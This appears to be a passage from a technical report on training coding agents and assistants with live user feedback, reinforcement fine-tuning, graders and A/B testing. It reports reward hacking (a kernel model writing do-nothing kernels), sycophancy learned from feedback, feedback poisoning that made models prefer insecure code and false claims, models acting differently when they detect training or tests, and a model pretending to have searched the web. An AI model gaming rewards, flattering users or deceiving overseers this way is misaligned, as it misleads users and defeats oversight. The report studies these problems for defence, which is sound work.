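In a later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models did less harm in the therapy setting, but more when users asked a general assistant for advice or discussed politics. The researchers traced part of the difference to the prompt. Describing the assistant as a therapist made larger models more cautious, but larger models were also better at detecting from users' writing style that they wanted approval.

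Most of the safety benchmarks tested didn't predict which models would become harmful. A benchmark for agreeableness predicted this strongly in the advice setting but not in the therapy setting.

Eshuijs and colleagues also found that safety training gave some protection. In the therapy setting, two models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size as those two showed little or no harm. Training can only reinforce behaviour that a model already produces, and safety training makes harmful responses rare. Their model wrote five responses to each prompt and learned by comparing them, so a very rare response seldom appeared. Williams and colleagues instead trained on the best and worst conversations from a large pool, where a harmful response that occurred by chance could stand out. Live training on billions of tokens may be closer to the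 pool method. A response that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would appear about 100 times in a million sessions, although a single update may give those few examples little weight.

### Dishonest feedback

When a shared model learns from all its users, people can also give it false feedback on purpose to change how it behaves for others. A competitor might want to make a product look bad, and a criminal might want a coding agent to suggest insecure code.

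Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, measured how far someone with an ordinary user's access could shift a model. In their main tests, a tenth of the 2,000 training examples were dishonest. After this training, a seven-billion-parameter model chose a false description of an invented animal on as many as 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. It chose false financial news 80.7% of the time, up from 34%. In open-ended coding tasks, 60% of its solutions contained an insecure pattern that the dishonest feedback had favoured. Its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed.

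The number of dishonest examples mattered more than their share. When 100 were mixed with 10,000 honest ones, the model still picked the false news 73% of the time. The researchers suggest that the dishonest examples all push the model in the same direction, and honest feedback on other subjects doesn't counteract them. If this holds at larger scale, having many users wouldn't be enough to protect a product.

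The effects were weaker in more realistic conditions. When the model answered freely, it mostly kept its original knowledge about the invented animals and the news. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were dishonest, it repeated the false claims in only 16% of answers. A different training method also had much smaller effects. The experiments used small open models and explicit ratings, and the researchers couldn't test the safeguards in commercial products. Cursor's signals, such as whether an edit stays in the codebase, probably take more effort to fake than a thumbs-up.

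Outsiders have tried to exploit feedback in older systems. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a survey of attacks that Google had seen, describes how spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate to shift Gmail's filter. They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so a large one-sided crowd isn't enough. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated coordinated rating on the system's historical data. They estimated that, among notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores, fewer than ten extra ratings per note could push up to 10.7% over the publication threshold. The test covered only the core scoring method, without X's other protections, and several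 of the researchers work on Community Notes.

### Limiting what any account can change

Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user contributes, or giving each additional report less weight. If a user's *n*th report counted 1/*n*, 200 reports would count as about six.

Suppose 50 dishonest accounts each supply 200 of the 100,000 sessions in a batch, or 10% of the data. A limit of five sessions per account per batch would reduce their total to 250, about 0.3% of the data if no honest account exceeds the limit. But 250 is more than the 100 examples that shifted Hillel and colleagues' model. With 33 updates a week, the same accounts could contribute 8,250 sessions, so the limit has to cover weeks of training as well as each batch. A limit also reduces the influence of honest people who use the agent all day, who may give the most informative feedback.

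*RLNVR* (2025), a preprint on learning from social media engagement, compares each score with the user's own baseline, so someone who approves of every response has no influence. An account that behaves normally except on one subject can still influence training.

Outlier checks look for accounts that react differently from everyone else, or for groups that always react alike. X uses a version of the group check, and it also holds some notes back to gather more ratings before their status becomes final. However, an honest expert can look like an outlier, such as the one engineer who rightly rejects a payment fix that drops the key when most users accept it. A check should therefore send unusual accounts to a person for review before excluding them. The team also has to link each session to its account, which makes the data harder to anonymise.

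### What a release gate can catch

A release gate is a set of tests, like Cursor's regression checks, that a new checkpoint must pass before customers receive it. It can catch a checkpoint that writes worse code, calls tools incorrectly or takes much longer. Bursztein adds two useful checks. The first is a fixed set of important cases that every new version must get right. For a coding agent, these could include a test that a customer pays only once. The second is to run the new version on real requests without showing users its answers, and measure how much those answers differ from the old version's.

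Gates mostly miss problems that nobody thought to test for. GPT-4o passed its tests because none of them measured agreeableness. The models that Hillel and colleagues corrupted scored about as well on general knowledge as they had before. A team can add tests for known problems, as OpenAI did after the rollback, but the next problem may be different. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting outputs from the conversations used in training, in addition to running standard benchmarks, because a targeted behaviour may appear only with the users who triggered it.

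An A/B test can miss targeted harm too. To detect a fall in dissatisfied follow-ups from 20% to 19.4%, a team needs roughly 71,000 follow-ups for each version, assuming the usual statistical standards. A large product can collect those in a few hours. If the change affected only 2% of users, the team would need about 3.6 million follow-ups for each version to get that many from affected users, and it would have to know which users to examine. If the affected users are pleased, more data wouldn't help, because the harmful version would look better.

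Short cycles make all of this harder. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, people can't spend days testing each checkpoint, and harms that take a week to appear can't influence the decision to release it. OpenAI had to watch GPT-4o for two days after its release before the problem was clear. At Cursor's pace, nine or ten newer checkpoints could have followed in that time.

After the GPT-4o release, OpenAI decided that behaviour problems could block a model's launch even when the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early, though these checks take people and time.

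A team could send frequent checkpoints only to volunteers and, after slower checks, promote one a week to everyone else. The volunteers would supply fresh training data, and a bad checkpoint would reach fewer people. But they would provide less feedback than the full user base, so each training cycle would take longer. Volunteers may also be unusually enthusiastic and skilled, so a model trained on their reactions might suit beginners less well.

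### Rolling back

When a fault gets through, the team needs stored copies of earlier checkpoints and a way to find the last good one. If the fault persists in every later version, the team can test the middle checkpoint, discard half of the range and repeat, which takes at most six tests for 33 checkpoints. A gradual change, such as Composer's falling editing rate, has no single first bad version, so the team has to decide how much decline is too much.

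Restoring an old checkpoint also discards every real improvement made since it was saved and doesn't repair the code that customers have already accepted. If dishonest feedback caused the fault, the team must also remove the sessions with that feedback from its stored data, or a later model trained on them could pick up the same fault.

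## Tuning a model in one customer's private environment

A model that learns from all its users can pick up bad feedback from some of them and pass the effects on to the rest. A company can avoid this by having its own version of a model trained, which also lets it use data it would never share publicly. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the company supplies the tasks and a verifier, or grader, and a provider usually runs the training. Most of the company's effort goes into finding work that software can score and making sure the scores are right.

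### From a task to a deployed model

Suppose the shop in the payment-retry example wants an agent that fixes bugs in its payment code. The shop first needs a task with a checkable outcome. In the talk *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, Zi and Hang of OpenAI's fine-tuning team advise against tasks that depend on taste, because the agent would have to guess at preferences. OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* suggests checking that qualified people, working separately with only the information the model gets, reach the same answer. "Make retries work after a refused charge" would probably pass, while "tidy up the charge client" wouldn't. The model also has to succeed occasionally before training, since otherwise there is no good attempt to reinforce.

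The shop then writes the grader. It can start with the two tests from the payment-retry task, which check that a retry succeeds after a refusal and that the customer pays only once. A grader can also combine several scores. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half its score depends on choosing the right label from "yes", "no" and "needs review", and the other half is another model's grade of its explanation. Grading the explanation reduces the reward for guessing, since a random guess among three labels would be right a third of the time.

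Hang advises giving partial credit, and InfoQ (2025) quotes him as finding that continuous rewards work better than pass-or-fail ones. Cosine, which makes coding agents, was stricter. According to Zi and Hang, it gave zero to any attempt that failed its correctness tests, and gave extra credit for style or self-testing only to working solutions. Successes were rare, so Cosine needed larger batches and more computing power. If a model passes 2% of the time, four attempts at a task will include at least one success only about 8% of the time, and 16 attempts about 28% of the time. The shop should probably still give zero to any attempt that charges a customer twice, because neat code doesn't make up for that error.

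Next the shop connects its tools. In OpenAI's version for agents, the training system calls the customer's tools over the internet and attaches the same identifier to every call in a rollout. The shop's server can use this identifier to give each rollout its own copy of the codebase and the payments twin, and to grade the final state of that copy. *Agent Reinforcement Fine Tuning* (Hang and Zhou, 2025) describes the tool endpoints as public, so the shop should require a password and connect only copies of its systems. Microsoft's April guide to fine-tuning (2026) also recommends time limits, rate limits and planned retries, because thousands of rollouts can overwhelm a tool built for a few employees.

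Some tools are too dangerous to run in training. Hang thinks imitation tools are useful for teaching a model to write well-formed calls, but poor for teaching it to reason about the results, such as those from a company's knowledge base.

Microsoft recommends measuring the starting model on 10 to 100 examples and improving the prompt as far as possible before training. The shop should split its tasks by date, using bugs from January to June for training, July's for choosing a checkpoint and August's for one final test. A random split could put reports of the same bug in both the training and test sets. The score on July's bugs will be slightly too high, because the shop picked the checkpoint that did best on them. With only 100 tasks in the August set, a gain of five points could easily be chance.

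OpenAI's guide suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred training examples. During training, staff should read rollouts as well as scores. If the final test goes well, the shop can first give the tuned model to a few engineers and compare it with the old one on new bugs.

The shop has to repeat the process when its systems or the base model change. Hang says the tools and graders will hopefully stay the same, so a customer can select a newer model and run the training again. That holds when only the model changes, but if the payments company changes how long it stores a key, the twin and the tests have to change too.

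### How a faulty grader misleads training

Suppose the starting model really succeeds on 20% of attempts, and the grader rejects 5% of good work and passes 10% of bad work. In 1,000 rollouts, this gives:

| | Grader passes | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Bad work | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The grader is right 91% of the time, but 80 of the 270 rollouts it rewards, about 30%, are failures. Failures are so common at the start that the small share the grader wrongly passes makes up much of what it rewards. If the true success rate rose to 60% and the grader's error rates stayed the same, only about 7% of rewarded rollouts would be failures.

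Wrongly passing bad work does more harm here than wrongly rejecting good work. If the shop's grader never rejected good work, 29% of rewarded rollouts would still be failures. With a stricter grader that rejected 20% of good work but passed only 2% of bad work, the share would be 9%.

If the errors are random, a good attempt earns 0.95 on average and a bad one 0.10, so training still favours good work, only more slowly. But if all 80 failures that passed used the same trick, that trick would earn 1 every time, more than honest work does, and the model would learn it. If the share of bad work that passes then doubled to 20%, the measured success rate would rise from 27% to 35% while the real rate stayed the same.

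Mako trains models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Zi and Hang describe how its model hacked its reward by calling existing PyTorch code, writing kernels that did nothing, or returning its input unchanged. Mako's staff found seven such hacks by reading the rollouts by hand. They then tightened the grading model's instructions and added a program that checked whether the kernel existed and could run.

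### Which services are still available

OpenAI launched reinforcement fine-tuning for its o4-mini model in May 2025 and later added a version for agents, which could tune GPT-5. It is now closing its fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on 7 May 2026. Those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. A tuned model also stops working when OpenAI retires its base model, which is scheduled for 23 October 2026 for o4-mini and 11 December 2026 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

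Other providers have kept or expanded their services:

| Service | Models | Access | Where training happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o4-mini, GPT-5 | Closing | OpenAI's servers |
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini, GPT-5 | GPT-5 only with Microsoft's approval, as of May 2026 | Microsoft's cloud |
| Microsoft Frontier Tuning | Microsoft's own MAI models | Private preview | Inside the customer's "compliance boundary" |
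| Amazon Bedrock | Open-weight models, including GPT-OSS and Qwen | Announced February 2026 | Amazon's cloud |
| The customer's own training | Any suitable open-weight model | Needs processors and specialist staff | The customer's machines |

The details for Foundry come from Microsoft (2026), which moved GPT-5 tuning out of preview in May. The details for Bedrock come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). Training services such as Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, are a middle option between Amazon's service and a company's own machines. The customer writes the training program, the service runs it on an open-weight model, and the customer can download the result.

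Microsoft sells Frontier Tuning as on-site work. In June it offered the service through engineers who work with the customer (*Frontier Tuning*, 2026), and in November it opened the preview to more customers (Microsoft, 2026). The consulting firm EY is one user. The "compliance boundary" means the systems that the customer's existing security and legal controls cover. If a company already keeps its documents with Microsoft, no new party receives the data, but the data are still in Microsoft's cloud.

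Hosting the tools doesn't keep all the data in-house either. With OpenAI's service, the shop's database and grading code could stay on its own servers, but the model has to read whatever the tools return, so any customer name in a look-up leaves the shop. OpenAI also receives the training prompts as an uploaded file, which it screens automatically. It offers separate pricing for running a tuned model to customers who agree to share their training and evaluation data, so a team trying to save money could share more data than it intended.

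*Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* (Jesson), a test by TensorZero, which makes software for building on language models, reports that OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training for o4-mini. In two of the test's experiments, fees for the model that graded the answers added almost 30% to the training charge. Microsoft offered lower rates for o4-mini in April 2026, and it halves the price for training on spare capacity. For an agent, the environment may cost more than the training. Cognition, for example, had to build a system that gave every rollout its own virtual machine.

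### Results that companies report

The companies that sell or use these services reported all the results in this table.

| Task | Training examples | Before | After | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition: choose which files to edit | About 100, then about 1,000 | Not given | +5 points, then +10 | Independence not stated |
| Ambience: choose among 70,000 medical billing codes | Not given | Not given | +5 points | Independence not stated |
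| Optimizely: write code for A/B tests | Not given | 66.1 | 83.6 | Mark-Bench, independence not stated |
| Amazon: carry out tasks in AppWorld | 72 | 39.2% | 72% | Public benchmark |

The first two cases come from Zi and Hang. Cognition trained a file-finding model on users' real requests and the files those users went on to edit, with F1 as the reward. The first 100 examples added about five points and the next 900 about five more, so a company could use a small trial to decide whether to collect a larger set. Without the baseline, though, it is hard to tell whether the ten-point gain made a poor model usable.

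Amazon's result is the best documented. AWS's *Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning* describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, with almost the same result that Chen and colleagues got at Apple. AWS puts the cost at 1% to 2% of that of commercial models with similar scores. AppWorld is a public simulation with ready-made checks, so Amazon didn't have to connect private systems or write a grader. Reinforcement learning couldn't fix some problems in Amazon's smaller models, such as failing to recognise that a question had no answer.

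OpenAI's own demonstration, also in Zi and Hang's talk, used FinQA, a public set of questions about financial reports. The agent had to find the right report among 2,800 and could make at most ten tool calls. Its validation reward rose from 0.53 to 0.65 in about 50 steps, while it used fewer tool calls and less reasoning. A model graded the answers, so some of the rise could come from answers that suited the grader better without being more accurate.

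Microsoft's *Don't rent a generic model. Tune your own*, a marketing page, gives more dramatic figures but fewer details. AT&T's tuned model beat GPT-6.1 Sol on held-out tests of network analysis at a fiftieth of the price. The page omits the small model's score before tuning, so it's unclear how much the tuning helped. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* cautions that Microsoft's price advantages in general might reflect promotional discounts.

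Woven by Toyota, which writes software for automated driving, found that its tuned model produced a ready-to-merge fix in 44% of the cases where fixes from general models had needed human rework. This doesn't show that the tuned model is better overall, because the comparison leaves out the cases that general models handled well. If a general model handled 80 of 100 cases well, the tuned model would fix about 9 of the other 20, but it would still do worse overall if it failed on 15% of the 80, which is 12 cases.

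Tax Heal's *Frontier Tuning* reproduces a statement from Microsoft's HR department that successful task completion rose from 13% to 87%. Frontier Tuning produces new instructions and a new harness along with the tuned model, so some of that gain may not come from the weights. The starting rate of 13% suggests that the original system lacked basic information about how the department works, which a search tool might have supplied.

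### When something cheaper works

If the agent fails because it doesn't know a rule, the shop can state the rule in the prompt. An instruction such as "After a refused charge, send a new key" takes almost no effort to add and works from the next session. If the agent lacks facts that change, such as prices or return policies, it should look them up, because training would store facts in the weights that soon go out of date. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples is often enough to get a consistent format. Microsoft advises against reinforcement fine-tuning for style or tone.

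Jesson's comparison supports this order. On a name-extraction task, reinforcement fine-tuning with 10 examples improved performance and cost $65.07, but supervised fine-tuning on all 127 examples worked better and cost $0.41. On command-line tasks, reinforcement fine-tuning on only two conversations improved performance and cost $168.57, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it. On customer service tasks, reinforcement fine-tuning lowered performance. The two methods started from different OpenAI models, so the comparison isn't exact, and all three tasks were public benchmarks.

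Tuning makes the most sense for a task that a company repeats very often, can check automatically, and performs with unusual tools. Suppose a tuned model saves $0.40 per task compared with a strong general model, and the project costs $50,000 including staff time. The company breaks even after 125,000 tasks. If a better general model replaces the tuned one after four months, that requires more than 31,000 tasks a month. An online shop might receive enough customer messages to justify tuning, but payment bugs would be too rare.

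A newer general model can overtake a tuned one within months. Two months after Cognition released SWE-1.7, Kimi K3 beat it on Cognition's own benchmark before any further training. Training Kimi K3 still helped, but it added less than half as many points as training had added to SWE-1.7's base model. Kimi K3 may also cost more to run. Before retraining, a company should test the newest general models on its held-out tasks, with the same prompt and tools.

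Tessl, which sells tools for reviewing agents' code, links OpenAI's withdrawal to the same trend. In 2025 OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning to businesses as the tailored alternative to a "store-bought suit". Microsoft's expansion suggests that there is still demand, though Microsoft also has its own new models to sell.

### Cursor's plan for single organisations

Cursor could tailor Composer to a customer by training it on live feedback from the customer's own staff, so the customer would not have to write a grader. Jackson and colleagues gave no results for this plan. The method would suit a company with an unusual programming language or strict internal conventions, because its engineers enforce these whenever they correct the agent.

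One company supplies much less feedback than all of Cursor's users. Detecting a fall in dissatisfied messages as small as Composer 1.5's takes roughly 71,000 follow-ups for each version. A company with 1,000 engineers who each send ten a day would need about two weeks to test one update. A company with 50 engineers would need more than a working year, and a few heavy users there could determine what the model learned. Cursor would probably have to start from the general Composer and rarely update each company's version. Most businesses also keep Privacy Mode on, so they would have to allow Cursor to train on their sessions.

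### Keeping customers apart and owning the result

A provider can store each customer's training changes as a small add-on to a shared model. LoRA, a common method, leaves the original weights alone and learns two thin matrices for each large one, whose product it adds to the large matrix. If the large matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin ones are 16 numbers wide, the add-on has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the original's 16.8 million. The provider runs one base model for everyone and loads the right add-on for each request.

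This separates customers only if the provider never loads the wrong add-on and never trains the shared model on their sessions. A customer can partly check the second condition by planting a secret in its sessions, such as an invented product name, and testing whether the provider's general models have learned it. The provider's records of rollouts need the same protection as the training data, since they contain everything the tools returned.

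Separation can also fail inside a company. If the shop tuned one model on both payroll records and customer messages, an employee who isn't allowed to see salaries might get them from the model, because models can repeat their training text. A search tool can check an employee's permissions before returning a document, but trained weights have no such check. The shop would need to tune separate models for sensitive departments or leave their data out of training.

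Providers' promises about ownership need careful reading. Microsoft's *Building a hill-climbing machine* tells customers that their institutional knowledge becomes part of the model and "stays yours". In describing its on-site engineering business, Microsoft promises not to use customers' data to train models "in ways that commoditize what differentiates them", which is narrower than a promise never to train on the data.

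Tuning a model in a private environment doesn't necessarily give the customer its weights. OpenAI's customers could use a tuned model only through OpenAI, and only until the base model retired. Microsoft continues to support some tuned models after the base model retires, as davevoutila (2026) describes in a Microsoft blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. Microsoft also plans to license the weights of some MAI models so that customers can control how they run them, but according to NetNewsLedger's *Microsoft introduces new AI models for coding and security* (2026), this is for "trusted customers" and Microsoft hasn't promised everyone unrestricted access. A company that tunes an open-weight model and downloads the result can keep running it without the provider, within the terms of the model's licence.

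The contract should also cover the tasks, graders and copies of company systems. A company that keeps these can use them to train the next base model, whereas a LoRA add-on works only with the base model it was trained on.

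## Checking that training has come closer to use

Training reward usually rises whether a team replays service traffic, learns from live users or tunes a model for one customer, but the model may only be getting better at the training tasks. To see whether it is also improving at real work, the team can check whether training scores predict results on fresh production tasks, then whether the model improves an outcome users care about in an A/B test, and finally whether it behaves the same way in training and in use.

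### Fresh production tasks

The team sets aside tasks from sessions that took place after it collected the training data, and runs several checkpoints on them. Suppose the training reward at four checkpoints is 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, while the success rate on these tasks is 50%, 55%, 57% and 54%. After the third checkpoint the model may have been learning tricks that work only in training, so the team should read the later rollouts before releasing the fourth.

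A three-point drop can also be due to chance. *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of when coding agents should stop, reports a standard error of 1.51 points for the difference between two evaluations of the same agent, with 178 tasks and two runs per task, so differences of up to about three points would be unremarkable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between that agent and a further-trained version, a team would need 1,184 tasks with two runs each, or 296 with eight. Extra runs can replace tasks at that rate only if chance is the only source of variation. Training usually helps on some tasks and hurts on others, so the team would probably need more tasks. The revised version of Meta's production benchmark had only 132 tasks, so each score has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way.

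Cursor claims that its own benchmark passes this check. Jain writes that CursorBench rankings follow the company's live measures more closely than public benchmarks do, but gives no correlation or sample size.

Meta published a fuller test on a conversational assistant in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a classifier to estimate whether a user will start another session within six hours. They ran each candidate version on 4,832 fixed examples, scored its replies with the classifier, and converted the difference from the current version's score into a predicted change in user engagement. They fixed the conversion, then tested it on eight later experiments with 113 comparisons. The classifier's raw score gave 72 definite predictions, 31 of them in the wrong direction. The converted score gave 75, of which 58 were right and none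 were in the wrong direction. For the other 17, the A/B test found no significant change.

Most of the improvement came from giving the conversion an input for whether the candidate belonged to a more or less capable class of model than the version it would replace. That input doesn't help a team comparing two checkpoints of one model. When both models were in the same class, 25 of the 42 definite predictions were right, and the gain over the raw score could have been chance. Li and colleagues use the method to choose which candidates to A/B test, which seems a reasonable use given that accuracy. The method also predicts engagement, which is not always a sign of a better model, since users engaged happily with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

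Even a perfect test on fixed requests can disagree with live results, because people change what they ask for. Suppose the old model succeeds on 80% of small jobs and 40% of large ones, and the new model on 84% and 50%. If a fifth of the requests are large, the new model succeeds on 77% overall and the old one on 72%. But if the new model's users come to trust it and make two-fifths of their requests large, its live success rate falls to 70%, below the old model's. According to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a team needs a live experiment unless it can argue that such shifts won't reverse the offline ranking.

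### How many sessions an A/B test needs

Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) warn in *REAP*, the revised account of Meta's benchmark, that A/B tests take weeks and can give some users a worse product in the meantime. Bursztein recommends running the new agent on real requests without showing users its answers, which avoids that risk but can't show how users would have reacted.

The length of an A/B test depends mostly on the size of the gain. Composer 1.5's 2.28% improvement in how often edits persist would be 1.6 points if 70% of edits had persisted before. For two groups of equal size, the number of independent sessions needed in each is:

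n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two persistence rates, counting one edit per session. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real gain (the test's power) at 80%. With rates of 0.700 and 0.716, n is about 7.85 × 0.413 / 0.000256, or roughly 13,000. Halving the gain to 0.8 percentage points would quadruple n.

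A smaller test can overstate a gain even when the result is significant. With 2,000 sessions per group, a measured gain must be at least 2.8 points to count as significant. If the true gain is 1.6 points, any significant gain the test measures will overstate it by at least 75%. The team should also choose its deciding measure beforehand. If it tests three unrelated measures at the 5% level, there is a 14% chance that at least one will show a significant change by luck.

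The formula assumes that sessions are independent, but one user's sessions resemble each other. A hurried user, for example, may keep nearly all of the agent's edits in every session. If each user contributes m sessions, the team has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike one user's sessions are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than different users' sessions and 1 if they are identical. The table assumes a ρ of 0.1.

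| Sessions per user | Sessions needed per group | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| 10 | 24,700 | 2,470 |
| 100 | 141,700 | 1,417 |

The test needs at least 1,300 users per group, however many sessions each person contributes. A company with 1,000 engineers, split into two groups of 500, couldn't reliably detect a gain smaller than about 2.5 points, however long the test ran. Comparing each user's rate with their own rate before the test helps, because it removes some of the lasting differences between people.

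The team should assign each engineer to one version and keep them on it. If it assigned individual sessions instead, an engineer could learn a habit from one version, such as writing longer requests, and carry it into sessions with the other.

### What the live measures leave out

Persistence, acceptance and follow-up messages all measure what a user does soon after the agent replies. The Friday-evening workaround for the payment retry would look like a success on all three. Weeks later, customers might pay twice because of it, and nothing in their complaints would connect the problem to the coding agent. The measures Google and Tencent have published don't cover what happens after engineers submit or accept the code.

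A team could link each edit to later bug fixes in the same lines, but defects are rare, so this takes far more data. If 2% of edits cause a defect within six weeks and a new model cuts that to 1.8%, detecting the difference takes about 73,000 independent edits per group and a six-week wait. A product that changes its model every five hours will have released about 200 newer versions by then. The team could instead keep a small random group of users on one old version for the whole period. That would measure the combined effect of all the updates, though it couldn't show which update caused a defect.

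In Meta's experiments, results after three days agreed with results after seven days in 88% of comparisons, so waiting longer may add little when the outcome is engagement. This is not evidence that three days is enough to find defects, which often go unnoticed until a particular event occurs, such as a lost reply from the payments service.

### Whether the model behaves the same in training and in use

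In Sequoia Capital's interview, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that a model can sometimes work out whether its environment is fake, and then "has different behaviors during RL than in production". He said the model has learned a few tricks that earn a better reward in the fake environment, so it tries them there. He didn't say how often this happens or how Cursor noticed it, and Cursor's technical report gives no measurement of it.

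Several groups have measured a related ability, telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to identify the source of 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Which model had written the real records accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like they seemed, so a team repeating this should use records written by the model it is testing.

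OpenAI found a much larger contrast between tests and real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own sessions. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of sessions from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The researchers then replayed real conversations up to a user's message and had the model write the next reply. On three measures of test awareness, the results for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic.

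*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) shows that six open-weight models distinguish test prompts from real ones in their internal activity, though this doesn't by itself mean that they act on the difference. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced results in tests of whether models behave as intended. Monitoring what a model writes about being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it notices a test, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges, because a model may notice and not mention it.

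These studies compare tests with real use, but none examined training rollouts. Coding environments for training look much like coding tests, so models can probably recognise many of them too. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates cues in the task from cues in the environment. Using real users' requests would remove exam-style wording from the task, and a more complete machine would remove signs in the environment, such as a repository with no edit history.

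OpenAI's work also suggests a way to find how much of the difference comes from the environment. The team takes requests that the current model has already handled for real users and runs the same model on them in the training environment. Because the model and the requests haven't changed, any consistent difference in behaviour comes from the environment. If the agent edits test files in 6% of these replays and 1% of the original sessions, about 200 independent sessions of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. The team can then fix one suspected cue at a time and repeat the comparison.

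Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release, and differences between their test environment and production explained most of their largest errors. Across 60 pairs of behaviours and releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, although for GPT-5.4, using the previous model's rates as the forecast did about as well on average. One behaviour, using the browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web, occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, compared with a forecast of 1.7. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the production environment, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

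Coding agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed. The same researchers used about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's own staff and had a language model imitate the tools' replies. Another model compared the real and simulated continuations of a session and tried to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulation only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the codebase as it had been at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A person or a stronger model might still find differences that this model missed.

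### Which method made the difference

A team that adopts several methods at once may pass all three checks without knowing which methods are worth using again. To find out, it can run an ablation, in which it removes one method, trains again with everything else the same, and compares the results. Published comparisons of this kind cover users' verdicts (the Qwen team), the harness (Tang, Tao and colleagues), stored search results (Peng and colleagues) and simulated users (Suh and colleagues).

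Small differences, like the 2.5 points that Tang, Tao and colleagues found for the harness, need repeated training runs to distinguish them from chance. If the scores of models trained with the same recipe had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

The gains from different methods can also overlap. Suppose a model scores 50% without replay or users' verdicts, 53% with either one alone, and 54% with both. A team deciding whether to keep replay needs to know that removing it from the full recipe lowers the score by one point. The three-point gain from adding replay to the bare recipe is the number to use when deciding what to build first.

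Because retraining a large model is expensive, Cursor tested the effect of extra pretraining on a smaller one. It has published no such test of its harness or its realistic environments. Jain describes a cheaper experiment in which Cursor removed semantic search from the live product without retraining. Removing the tool mattered most for questions about larger codebases. The experiment measures how much the current agent relies on semantic search, but an agent trained without it might have learned to manage with ordinary text search.

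Live training also lacks a full ablation. Jackson and colleagues' A/B test measures improvement in Composer 1.5, but it doesn't show whether training on simulated tasks with the same amount of computing would have improved the model more. To find out, a team could train one copy of a checkpoint on live user reactions and another on simulated tasks, with equal computing, and then give each copy to a random group of users. The comparison should count the time the first copy spends waiting for users to respond, because the second could keep training during that time.
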